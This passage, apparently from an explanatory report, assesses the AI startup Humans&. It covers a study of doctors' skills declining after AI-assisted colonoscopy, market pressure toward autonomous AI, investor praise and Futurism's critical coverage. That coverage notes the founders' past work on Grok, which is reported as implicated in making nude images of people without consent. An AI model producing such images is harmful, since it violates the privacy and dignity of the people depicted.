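Working alongside AI doesn't guarantee that people keep their skills either. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help spot growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The rate fell even though the doctors did the procedures themselves throughout, but other changes at the clinics might explain some of the fall. Sorensen's idea of AI as a patient tutor that questions people and leaves the thinking to them might protect skills better, though it would often be slower than getting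 the answer from the AI.

One company can't remove the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But it could show that collaborative AI is good enough to win customers, and larger developers might then copy the approach. This is roughly Sorensen's aim; he writes that the company wants to "alter the momentum of the entire field". If autonomous systems remain much cheaper, though, keeping people in important roles will probably require laws or agreements that bind every competitor.

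### What others have said about Humans&

We found no published assessment of the company's framing by an outside alignment researcher. The research cited above on automation bias, manipulation and disempowerment is about AI in general.

Most of the praise comes from people with a stake in the company. Its investors Felicis and Scale Venture Partners both endorsed its plan to train AI for collaboration, and Sorensen, an employee, called the mission "incredibly ambitious and far-reaching". TWiST Ticker, which had no obvious stake, headlined its article *Finally, an AI that doesn't want your job!* The praise is all about the product or jobs, so it offers little support for a safety claim.

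There is also no known complaint from a named critic that the launch statement was unclear. Such a complaint would be understandable, since even sympathetic accounts differed over whether the AI would connect people with each other or with machines.

The harshest coverage was Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His Top Priority*. It set the founders' talk of empowering people beside their $480 million in funding, and noted that some of them had worked on Grok, which was implicated in making nude images of people without their consent.

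The mockery is fair as a warning against taking a company's good intentions on trust. Having worked on Grok doesn't make Zelikman and He responsible for everything it did, but it is a good reason to ask what they would do differently at their own company. The article contains less about the design itself, and a collaborative assistant could be safer or more manipulative regardless of its founders' past work.
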